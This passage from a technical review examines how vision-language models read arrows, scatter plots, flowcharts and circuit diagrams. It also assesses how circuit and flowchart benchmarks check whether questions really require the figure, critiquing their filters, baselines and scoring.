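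The information the probes could detect hardly changed after retraining, and the researchers infer that the model learned to use signals it already had. It may also have learned what the question meant. The question asks whether the edge between A and B runs "forward" or "backward", but doesn't state that "forward" means from A to B. A model could therefore see the arrow correctly and take "forward" to mean left to right. A few examples would correct that. Cheng and colleagues explained the notation in their prompts, and Qwen3-8B was right about nearly every arrow between boxes with initials, though it may have relied on position alone.

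The path question doesn't have this ambiguity. Training the language model alone raised accuracy on it by only 3.2 points, and training the encoder too raised it by another 8.9 points. The encoder's output seems to have been part of the problem, at least for paths.

### Teaching an encoder to see arrows

Terashita, Tozaki and colleagues (2025) retrained the encoder itself in *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?*. They used CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Training moves an image's vector closer to its caption's vector and away from the vectors of other captions. Yoshida (2024) had probed CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, and found no simple representation of arrow direction in either.

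Terashita and colleagues generated 100,000 diagrams with two to eight lettered points and random arrows, and kept a tenth of them for testing. Each diagram has a caption listing its arrows. The letters have no meaning and the same graph can appear in many layouts, so neither labels nor positions suggest which way an arrow points. They probed the encoder before and after retraining. They also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write out the arrows from each encoder's output. The results below are for the larger of two CLIP encoders.

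| Encoder | Probe: direction | Probe: connected or not | Edge F1 of the transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 50.9% | 72.5% | 0.668 |
| Retrained CLIP | 86.0% | 73.5% | 0.966 |

The transcriptions are good evidence that the original encoder was limiting the system, because GPT-2 had the same training and only the encoder differed. A smaller encoder gained much less, from 0.413 to 0.516, even though its direction probe improved almost as much. Retraining also taught the encoder to ignore layout. Given one diagram, the retrained version could almost always find others with the same arrows in different positions, which the original could rarely do.

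The probe for connections is misleading here. A transcription with an edge F1 of 0.966 has to include nearly every connection, yet the probe could detect a given connection only 73.5% of the time. One possible reason is that a linear probe, which applies a cutoff to a weighted sum, can't decode some simple codes. Suppose the encoder represents the arrow between A and B as +1 for A to B, −1 for B to A, and 0 for no arrow. A linear probe can detect the direction perfectly from the sign. But 0 lies between +1 and −1, so no single cutoff separates connected from unconnected pairs. The best cutoff correctly classifies every unconnected pair and half the connected ones, which gives 75% accuracy on a balanced test.

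The original encoder may also have contained more information about direction than its probe score of 50.9% suggests. A system that found every connection and guessed every direction would have an edge F1 of 0.5, and GPT-2 scored higher than that with the original encoder. GPT-2 could have reached 0.667 by listing every connection in both directions, but it probably didn't do this, because no training caption listed a connection both ways. GPT-4o scored 0.500, but it wasn't trained on these diagrams, so comparing it with the retrained system isn't fair.

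Terashita and colleagues credit the improvement to removing cues from labels and positions. Their experiment can't establish that, because retraining also gave the encoder some 90,000 diagrams, each with an exact list of its arrows. They didn't compare the retrained encoder with one trained on the same number of diagrams with familiar labels and conventional layouts. They also didn't put it into a general vision-language model, so its effect on ordinary diagram questions is unknown.

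### Reading positions in charts

A model can also lose information after the encoder has registered it. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models with questions about scatter plots of up to 16 points, each with its own combination of colour and shape. LLaMA-3.2-11B listed the points' coordinates with 91% accuracy on the simplest plots and 20% on the most crowded. Probes on its encoder read the coordinates with 100% accuracy, but probes on its language model were always less accurate.

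Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the transfer of information from the encoder to the language model. Supplying the correct coordinates as text substantially improved the answers of LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, so these models could do much of the arithmetic. InternVL3-14B, which listed coordinates almost perfectly, gained little. In plots of 16 to 128 points, correct coordinates made all three models worse at judging overall patterns, such as the strength of a correlation, which suggests that a long list of numbers is a poor substitute for the picture in that task.

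The probes had an easier task than the models. The researchers trained a separate probe for each coloured shape, so each probe only had to locate one particular shape, while a model also had to determine from the question which shape to locate. Position is also a much simpler property than topology, because to represent an arrow, an encoder has to relate the arrowhead to two objects that may be far apart.

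Tartaglini and colleagues also swapped activations between pairs of plots. At the encoder's first layer, swapping the patches that contained the points always made the model give the answer for the other plot, as expected, because a swap that early amounts to changing the picture. In deeper layers, swapping only those patches worked less often because information about the points had spread to other patches. Similarly, changing only the activations at a junction in a circuit diagram might leave information about the junction in other patches.

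### Looking at the right place

At each layer, a transformer gives every earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much of that token's information goes into the current token. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, compared these weights with image regions that people had marked as containing the answer. The images were mostly documents and photographs with text in them. In the deeper layers, the marked regions received more attention than the rest of the image even when the model answered incorrectly.

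The researchers take this to mean that the models perceived the evidence but failed to use it. But attention only shows where a model takes information from, and that information may be wrong. A model could attend to the spot where two wires cross and still fail to detect whether there is a junction dot.

Darkening the parts of the image that received little attention raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 points across eight models. Instructing the models to attend to the visual evidence changed their scores by less than one point. The darkening may have helped the models use what they had already read in the image, or it may have helped them read the image by removing distractions. For four of the eight models, a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, determined which regions to leave bright, so their gains are not evidence that they had found the right place themselves.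 The other four gained 5.5 points on average.

The answer to these questions is usually in one spot, such as the date on a receipt. But darkening everything except one component of a circuit diagram would remove the connections the model needs.

### Can activations reveal a guess?

*Mirage Probes* tries to use probes to detect whether a particular answer came from the image. It follows the discovery that models describe images they never received, and it tests two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, on medical and university-level questions.

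To train such a probe, the researchers need examples of answers that came from the image and answers that didn't. They can't identify these directly, so they run each question with and without its image. If the two responses give the same answer in similar words, the researchers label the response given with the image as a mirage. If the model says it can't answer when run without the image, they label the response given with the image as a non-mirage. They leave out unclear cases.

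These labels describe behaviour, and either can be wrong about how the model reached its answer. A model may use the image even when it could have given the same answer without it. A model that declines to answer without a circuit drawing may still guess between series and parallel when it is given one.

With the labels as they are, the probes did better than chance. The researchers reworded each question several times and trained on pairs of responses with opposite labels, so that a probe couldn't just learn which topics went with which label. An ordinary linear probe was 72.2% accurate for Ovis and 61.2% for Qwen. A classifier that used only the words of the responses scored 64.9% and 52.2%, so the activations seem to contain information that the words don't. The margin is probably a little inflated, because the paper reports the best of three ways of averaging the activations. In one of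 the results for Ovis, the word-only classifier scored 66.7% and a probe 63.3%, although the paper states that the probes did better in every comparison.

Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image scored far higher, at 91.8% and 77.4%. But the labels also come from comparing the model with and without the image, so these probes may largely recover the labelling method.

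*Mirage Probes* also suggests that some mirages involve a false image inside the model and others come from text alone. It bases this hypothesis on differences between benchmarks and doesn't test it with interventions. Circuits redrawn with different connections would provide better labels for training a probe. The probe could learn to separate answers that change correctly with the connections from answers that stay the same, which would be closer to measuring visual grounding.

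### Where the arrow goes missing

Models may answer questions about relations wrongly because the encoder loses information about those relations. Terashita and colleagues provide the strongest support, since a better encoder nearly eliminated the errors in GPT-2's transcriptions. But Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder must keep some of this information, because the language model learned to answer many more direction questions from the same encoder's output.

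That result favours a different explanation, that the language model fails to use the information it receives. *DISSECT* also supports this explanation, since it found that open models answered better from their own descriptions of a figure than from the figure itself. The two explanations are hard to separate, because an encoder may represent an arrow in a form that one language model can't read and another can, or that the same model can read after more training. Whether the arrow counts as lost or as unused then depends on what comes after the encoder.

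A third explanation is that training rewards answers that don't need the relation. This concerns the cause of the failure and is compatible with the other two explanations. In standard training, if a model gives the correct answer a probability p, the correction to that answer's score is proportional to 1 − p. If the labels "fox" and "rabbit" already make the correct answer 95% likely, 1 − p is 0.05. With meaningless letters and two equally likely answers, 1 − p is 0.5, so the correction is ten times as large. For a food web in which the rabbit eats the fox, 1 − p would be 0.95, but such diagrams are rare.

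This would explain why Qwen3-32B could read arrows between initials but often got them wrong when familiar names suggested the opposite relation. It less clearly explains why some models can't read arrows at all, because they may have had too few examples. Yoshida and colleagues searched the training texts of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, and found that only about 800 of 1.2 million described which way an arrow pointed. With so few, a model would be unable to read arrows even if every example required the image.

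To help separate these causes, researchers could train two copies of an encoder on equally many diagrams, one copy on diagrams with familiar labels and layouts and the other on diagrams with letters in random positions. If only the second copy learned to read arrows, the shortcuts in ordinary diagrams would be the cause. If both learned equally well, the shortage of examples would be the more likely cause.

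## How benchmarks of circuits, flowcharts and engineering drawings check that the figure is needed

A benchmark can reveal that a model missed an arrow only if its questions can't be answered without the figure. Benchmark designers mainly use four checks for this, and each lets through some questions that don't need the figure.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A model tries each question without the figure | Questions this model reliably answers from the text | Questions a stronger or better-informed model could answer from the text |
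| A verifier chooses between the right figure and a similar one | Questions paired with the wrong figure | Questions whose text repeats the figure |
| People judge the question | Text that repeats the figure, even in a hard problem | Cues and common knowledge the judges don't notice |
| A program writes questions from the source structure | Memorised items and clues left by a human question-writer | Predictable answers, and answers the drawing doesn't show |

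### Filtering with a text-only model

Li and colleagues took the problems for EEE-Bench from official exams and online sources, keeping a problem only if at least two sources gave the same answer. They then gave GPT-4 each question twice without its figure, and removed the question if both answers were correct. Of the 2,860 remaining problems, 72% are multiple-choice, and nearly all the rest have numerical answers.

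Chimera's filter also required two correct answers before removing a question. It has the same weakness, because it will usually keep a question if the text narrows the answer to two options. GPT-4 could also fail a question for reasons unrelated to the figure. For example, if the text fully describes a circuit and asks for the voltage after three milliseconds, GPT-4 could get the algebra wrong. The question would then stay in the benchmark, and a stronger model may later solve it from the text alone.

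One published problem states that the sliding contact of a variable resistor AB is at the midpoint and asks for the voltage across another resistor, R. The options are half the voltage across AB, less than half, more than half, and all of it. A student who has seen such circuits could guess "less than half" without the figure, because connecting a resistor across one half of a voltage divider lowers the voltage there. GPT-4o, which was given the figure, answered "half".

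Li and colleagues also ran GPT-4 without figures on the finished benchmark. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and input | All problems | Circuit theory |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 17.45 | 16.89 |
| GPT-4, question only | 25.52 | 22.47 |
| GPT-4, question and a caption by GPT-4o | 28.22 | 27.20 |
| GPT-4V, question and figure | 40.21 | 36.32 |
| GPT-4o, question and figure | 46.78 | 40.88 |

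They conclude from the 21.3-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o that the figures are indispensable. The figures clearly matter, but two flaws in the baseline make the size of the gap unreliable.

GPT-4's 25.5% is probably lower than what a different model of similar ability would score on the same questions, because GPT-4 had already been used to filter out questions it could answer without the figures. Suppose it could reliably answer a fifth of the original questions this way and guessed on the rest. It would score about 34% on the full set, but only about 17%, the chance level, after the filter removed the questions it could answer. A different model that could answer some of the remaining questions without their figures would still score above chance.

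The second flaw is that the comparison uses different models. GPT-4V, a closer relative of GPT-4, scored 6.6 points below GPT-4o when both had the figures, so about a third of the 21.3-point gap may reflect GPT-4o's greater ability. Testing GPT-4o with and without the figures would isolate their effect, but the paper's main results don't include GPT-4o without them. If GPT-4's score is still used to estimate how much the text contributes, the text alone accounts for 28% of GPT-4o's performance above chance and 35% of GPT-4V's.

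Li and colleagues also treat the small gain from captions, 2.7 points, as a sign that the figures are indispensable. But a caption contains only what GPT-4o put into words. Captions raised GPT-4's score on electronic devices from 19.2% to 30.6% but slightly lowered it on analog circuits, from 26.6% to 25.2%, perhaps because GPT-4o described graphs better than wiring.

GPT-4's text-only score is still useful for judging the weaker models. Eight of the nine open models scored between 19.5% and 25.2% with the figures, which is lower than GPT-4 scored without them, so their scores are not evidence that they read the drawings.

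Using several models to filter, and a different model for the baseline, would remove the first flaw. The filter would need a rule that allows for lucky guesses, unlike B-Clean, which discards a question after a single correct answer.

### Swapping in a similar figure

*CircuitReason-1k* (Yang, An and colleagues, August 2026) combines a text-only test with one that swaps figures. The benchmark has 1,000 problems from 27 university textbooks, problem collections and sets of solutions. Software searched 18,576 pages and found 4,039 candidate problems and 5,053 candidate figures. Neighbouring pages had many similar circuits, so the software could easily attach a question to the wrong figure.

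In the image-shuffle test, a verifier receives a question q with two diagrams in random order. One is the diagram that belongs to the question, I⁺, and the other is a diagram from the same subject area, I⁻. The verifier has to pick out I⁺ and confirm that it is complete and doesn't reveal the answer. In the text-only test, the verifier receives the question alone and judges whether the text already gives the circuit's topology and values. Yang and colleagues want every question to satisfy

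Match(q, I⁺) > Match(q, I⁻) and Answerable(q) = 0.

Match stands for how well a diagram fits the question, and Answerable is 0 if the text alone is not enough.

The first condition doesn't show that a question needs its figure. For the question about a 4-ohm and an 8-ohm resistor "in series", a verifier choosing between drawings of a series circuit and a parallel circuit would easily pick the right one, because the text states how the resistors are connected. For "What current flows through R1?", both drawings would fit and the verifier could only guess, although this question depends most on its figure. The image-shuffle test is good for finding mismatched figures, but it works by finding overlap between the text and the drawing.

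The text-only test has to catch cases where the overlap is too large. It should reject the series question, since the text gives both the values and the connection. It could still miss a question whose answer doesn't depend on the information the text leaves out. For example, a textbook problem in another benchmark, CircuitSense, gives a resistance of 2 ohms, an inductance of 1 millihenry and a capacitance of 0.4 microfarads, and asks for the resonant frequency. The text doesn't state how the components are connected, but the standard formula, 1/√(LC), gives 50,000 radians per second for both the simple series and parallel circuits.

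These checks also don't rule out memorization, since a model trained on the textbook may recall the answer even when the question text gives neither the circuit's topology nor its component values.

It is also unclear how much the two tests affected the benchmark. Neither is among the six conditions that Yang and colleagues say a problem must meet, which include a traceable source, the correct figure and a question that doesn't leak its answer. They call the tests diagnostics, describe the formula as the "desired relation" and don't report how many problems passed. A released problem may therefore have failed one of the tests.

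A separate model tried to solve each problem from the final question and diagram. When it failed, Yang and colleagues only checked the source again. Removing the problems it failed would have introduced a common bias by favouring circuits that current models can already read.

Swapping the figure would better test whether a model relies on it if the model had to answer the question with both the original and the swapped figure, such as a series circuit and that circuit redrawn in parallel.

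### Redrawing the same content

Some researchers have changed how a figure looks without changing its content. If a model answers from the text, its answers should stay the same.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 83 textbook problems with printed diagrams, and it failed 17. They then made four hand-drawn versions of the diagrams for 66 of these problems. Gemini solved between 40 and 47 of the 66, depending on the version. At most 17 of the 66 were among its earlier failures, so it had solved at least 49 of them with the printed diagrams. It therefore solved at least two fewer problems with the best drawings and at least nine fewer with the worst. A difference of two could be random variation, but nine is better evidence that Gemini was using the diagrams.

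In *FlowVQA*, Singh, Chaurasia and colleagues (2024) took 1,500 questions that models had answered correctly and turned the flowcharts so that they ran from bottom to top. GPT-4V then got 85.7% right, and Qwen-VL-chat, an older open model, got 76.1%. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to a bias towards charts that run downwards and to poor visual grounding.

The losses could equally suggest that the models were using the charts, since a model that ignored them would have repeated its answers. Some of the losses may also be due to chance. All 1,500 answers were correct the first time, a few of them probably by luck, so accuracy would have fallen somewhat on a second run with the original charts. Singh and colleagues don't report such a run.

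### What human judges can and can't tell

People can notice that a question's text repeats its figure even when the problem is too hard for a text-only model to solve. *ElectroVizQA* (2024) relies on its question writers to do this. The text of its 626 multiple-choice questions on digital electronics must not explain what the figure shows. This rule excludes the first wording of the circuit question, but a model can still use clues in the answer options or guess from general knowledge.

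FlowVQA used GPT-4 to convert how-to articles and short computer programs into 2,272 flowcharts and to write most of the questions. Five annotators, who saw each question next to its chart, rated the questions for qualities such as correctness, complexity and fit with the chart, and the lowest-rated half were discarded. A high rating therefore means that a question suits its chart, but doesn't show that the chart is needed to answer it.

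In one published example, Derek has copied an old spreadsheet and wants to make sure the copy worked before he reports back. The question is what he should look for or do next. The answer is to look for a success message and click "OK", which anyone who uses a computer might guess without the chart. A judge who has just read the chart may not realise how easy the answer is to guess.

Even judges who look for questions that can be answered without the figure miss many of them, as GPT-5's score without images on *DISSECT*'s screened biology questions showed. People also disagree about what counts as enough information, as Croteau and Heffernan's two labellers sometimes did.

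A more reliable check would be to have people answer the questions without the figures, as the students in MathVerse did. Their scores would measure how well a well-informed reader can guess the answers, although a model may know far more than these readers.

### Generating the questions from the source structure

A program that has a diagram's source structure can write questions that contain almost no information about the diagram. *FlowLearn* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for 10,000 simulated flowcharts, each with three to ten boxes named with random English words. A typical question asks whether "An arrow points from node 'a' to node 'b'" is true, with two box names in place of the letters. General knowledge doesn't help answer it, and the wording contains no clues left by a human writer.

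Pan and colleagues report accuracy separately for true and false statements, which gives a simple test for guessing. A model that ignores the chart and answers "true" with probability t gets a share t of the true statements right and 1 − t of the false ones, so its average is 50% whatever t is. InternLM-XComposer2 got 85% of the true statements about arrow direction right and 49% of the false ones. It leaned heavily towards "true", but its average of 67% suggests that it also used the charts.

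GPT-4V averaged 38%, with 15% on true statements and 61% on false ones. Blind guessing wouldn't produce a score that far below 50%, but the scoring counted a reply as wrong if it contained both "true" and "false" or neither. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-4V on only 100 items per task.

FlowLearn's questions about 3,858 charts from scientific papers are less protected against being answered from the text alone. The true statements come mostly from captions, and annotators changed a few words to make the false ones. A model that knows the field may find a false statement implausible without looking at the chart.

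Generated questions can still have predictable answers. CircuitVQA, a 2024 dataset by Mehta and colleagues, has more than 115,000 questions on printed and hand-drawn circuits. According to Yang and colleagues, most are template questions about junctions and the number, values and positions of components. If most circuits in a collection have one battery, a model that answers "one" when asked how many batteries there are will usually be right, even without seeing the circuit. Early photograph benchmarks had a similar problem, because "tennis" was often the right answer to questions about sports.

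Source structures can also contain information that isn't in the drawing, as with the "connectedTo" labels in FlowGen's data.

FlowVQA allows a rough comparison because it includes both kinds of question. GPT-4V scored 89.0% on questions about facts in the boxes and 89.9% on questions about everyday scenarios, all written by GPT-4, but 46.7% on questions that a program generated from the graph. Singh and colleagues call the prompt "text-only few-shot" because its worked examples had no images, but the model did receive the chart. The program's questions are harder to answer from general knowledge, but many also require counting across a large chart, so the gap doesn't measure how often GPT-4V relied on what it already knew.

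### When generated problems are also harder

The same difficulty affects the main conclusion of *CircuitSense* (Akbari, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 2,986 problems from textbooks, courses and other sources, and 5,020 generated by a program that places components on a grid, writes the netlist and derives the correct equation from it. A typical question asks for the voltage at node 3 as a formula, and gives no values or connections.

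The table shows accuracy on circuit-analysis problems in percent.

| Model | Textbook, with options | Textbook, without options | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7 | 70.3 | 19.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7 | 34.8 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.1 | 22.8 | 5.0 |
| GLM-4.5V | 22.4 | 28.8 | 4.1 |

Akbari and colleagues conclude that the models rely on eliminating options and on familiar patterns. The options seem to have helped Claude Sonnet 4 a lot. Gemini's score fell 10 points without them, but losing the chance to guess among five options would explain about half of that drop. GLM-4.5V did better without options, although the paper describes a general collapse.

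The drop on generated problems is harder to interpret because these problems require a complete symbolic formula. The published examples suggest that some of the errors had nothing to do with the drawing. In one circuit with seven resistors, current flows through only three of them, R1, R5 and R6. The others are on a dead end or in a loop with no source. For the voltage at node 2, Gemini answered

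V1 (R5 + R6) / (R1 + R5 + R6).

Gemini picked out the right resistors. The reference answer is Gemini's formula divided by s, the frequency variable, so the benchmark's algebraic comparison would count Gemini's answer as wrong. The extra s appears because the reference treats V1 as a constant voltage and converts it to the frequency domain. In another example, which has a controlled source, Gemini's formula looks different from the reference but is algebraically identical.

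Nobody could guess either formula from the question, so these two answers are strong evidence that Gemini read the drawings. Correct answers to generated problems are convincing because the text reveals so little. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, since the error may come from any step after the reading.

In a further experiment, Akbari and colleagues partly separated those steps by giving models block diagrams of control systems with either full mathematical expressions or simple labels such as G1 in the blocks. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 7.9% with the expressions and 28.5% with the labels, so algebra caused many of its failures. The paper reports the same pattern for all models, but GPT-4o did worse with the labels, solving 1.8% compared with 9.6% with the expressions.

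*CIRCUIT* (2025) varies its problems in a more limited way, with five sets of numbers for each of its 102 templates, 93 of which have diagrams. New numbers prevent a model from repeating a memorised result, but it could still recall the right formula for a familiar circuit because the connections stay the same.

### Supplying the netlist

*SPARC* (Sadia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added netlists to circuit questions, which shows whether a model lacked information about the circuit. Its first set, CktBench, has 1,205 circuit questions from EEE-Bench, which had already passed that benchmark's text-only filter. The second, NetQ, has 495 questions that a language model wrote from simulations of known netlists. Some change a value and ask for the result, such as the new current if a resistor becomes 20 kilohms.

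The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Input | GPT-5.1, CktBench | GPT-5.1, NetQ | Claude Sonnet 4, CktBench | Claude Sonnet 4, NetQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and figure | 44.7 | 41.2 | 51.7 | 39.1 |
| Question, figure and netlist | 46.2 | 52.5 | 47.1 | 54.8 |
| Question and netlist | 46.0 | 55.8 | 46.1 | 57.2 |

On NetQ, the netlist helped both models considerably, so they had failed to get some of that information from the figures. On CktBench, it made little difference to GPT-5.1 and slightly lowered Claude's score. This could mean that the models already read those circuits well, that the questions didn't depend much on the circuit, or that the calculations were the main obstacle.

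The results for the SPARC system favour the last explanation, at least for GPT-5.1. In SPARC, a language model writes a program for SPICE, the standard circuit simulator, which then does the calculation. With correct netlists, SPARC with GPT-5.1 scored 83.1% on CktBench and 81.4% on NetQ. With netlists that software had extracted from the figures, the scores fell to 65.3% and 50.7%. Many of the answers therefore depend on the circuit, but this shows in the scores only when the calculation is reliable.

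These comparisons don't include a test with the question alone. Such a test would be especially useful because Sadia and colleagues accept a numerical answer within 0.5 of the correct one. If that margin is absolute and the answers are in amperes, a reply of zero would be marked correct for any current up to half an ampere. Currents in transistor circuits are often thousandths of an ampere, so a model could score well on such questions without a figure or a netlist.

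### Needing the image but not the drawing

Images from engineering manuals may contain a table as well as a drawing, which complicates the check. For *Enginuity*'s 60 expert-written questions, the model receives one tall image with an exploded view of the equipment above its parts table. To answer "What is the part number of item 14?", it only has to find row 14 in the table. It would almost certainly fail without the image, so a standard image-free test would count the question as visually dependent. To test whether the drawing is needed, the benchmark would have to remove it and keep the table. An expert checked that every question was answerable from the source material, but that doesn't show whether answering required the drawing.

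In the larger task in *Enginuity*, the model instead receives only the drawing and has to list every numbered part with its name and other details. The main score is the share of item numbers on the drawing that appear in the model's list. The best models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-VL-32B, reached 86.5%.

This score doesn't penalize extra numbers. The drawings have 23 parts on average, so if the numbering starts at 1, a model could list the numbers from 1 to 100 and score close to 100% on most of them without seeing any drawing. *Enginuity* compares the models with a program that extracts text from the drawing and searches it for numbered entries. The program scored 1.2%, and *Enginuity* concludes that the task requires genuine understanding of diagrams. But the program was searching for a parts list that the drawing doesn't contain. A fixed list of numbers would be a much stronger baseline.

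Part names are a better test, since the model has to infer them from the shapes. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average word-overlap score, 0.18 out of 1. A model that guessed "bolt", "nut" and "washer" would still match some of the words, and a run without the drawings would show how many.

### What the circuit scores can show

Of the benchmarks in the next table, only EEE-Bench reports in its main results how models score without the image. The CircuitVQA entry is based on Yang and colleagues' description of that benchmark.

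| Benchmark | What the text gives away | Check on the need for the figure | Image-free score in main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEE-Bench | Some circuit details, and options for 72% of problems | Two attempts by text-only GPT-4 | 25.5% (GPT-4) |
| CircuitReason-1k | The quantity wanted and its direction | Image-shuffle and text-only tests, no pass rates | None |
| CircuitSense, textbook problems | Sometimes every value | None described | None |
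| CircuitSense, generated problems | The node or quantity wanted | Questions from source structure | None |
| CircuitVQA | The kind of component or position | Template questions | None described |
| SPARC, CktBench | As in EEE-Bench | EEE-Bench's filter | None |
| SPARC, NetQ | Some changed values | Questions from netlists | None |
| Enginuity, parts lists | The kind of drawing and the fields to fill in | Text-extraction program, which still receives the drawing | None |
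| Enginuity, questions | Often an item number | Expert review | None |
| FlowVQA | A scenario, sometimes with an obvious next step | Human ratings, and some questions from source structure | None |
| FlowLearn, simulated charts | The names of two boxes | True and false statements from source structure | None |

This matters most for CircuitReason-1k, where some models now score highly. GPT-5.6-sol solved 84.8% of the problems, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B 84.3%, Kimi-K2.6 84.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open Qwen3-VL-235B scored about 20 points lower, and the weakest of the nine models, InternVL3.5-8B, scored 6.3%. All nine date from August 2026 or earlier, so the best current score is probably higher than 84.8%.

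Luck can't explain much of the top scores, because the problems have no answer options and a model has to get every requested quantity right. Either the models read the circuits, or they got the necessary information from the text or from memory.

It is unknown how much of GPT-5.6-sol's 84.8% score depended on the figures. If the model could solve f% of the problems without their figures, then it solved at least (84.8 − f)% only with the figure. That minimum is 64.8% if f is 20, but only 24.8% if f is 60. The text-only test gives some reason to expect a low f, but the use of published textbooks with solutions is a reason to expect a higher one.

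The ranking of the top models also gives no evidence of how well they read the figures. GPT-5.6-sol and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B differ by five problems out of 1,000, and each score has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Even a large difference between two models could come from calculation or memory rather than reading.

The scores also don't fall steadily as the reasoning gets longer. Yang and colleagues emphasise that all nine models did worse on problems with long chains of dependent steps than on problems with a routine sequence of steps. But four of the models, including Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worst on the problems with the shortest derivations. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored 77.0% on the shortest problems, 89.5% on the routine ones and 82.8% on the longest. Some short problems may depend on a detail of the drawing that is easy to misread, though the results don't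 establish this.

A model's score also depends heavily on which circuit problems it is given. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 79.5% of Chen and colleagues' first set of textbook problems and 58.1% of a smaller set from a different book. On CircuitSense, it scored 70.3% on textbook problems without answer options and 19.1% on generated problems.

The contrast is even greater between circuits and other diagrams. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B nearly matched the best score on CircuitReason-1k, but answered only 27% to 29% of the questions about FlowGen's crowded flowcharts from the image. Its built-in reasoning mode was on for the circuits but off for the flowcharts, which may explain part of the difference. Running the nine models on the same 1,000 circuit questions without the figures would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the text and from memory.
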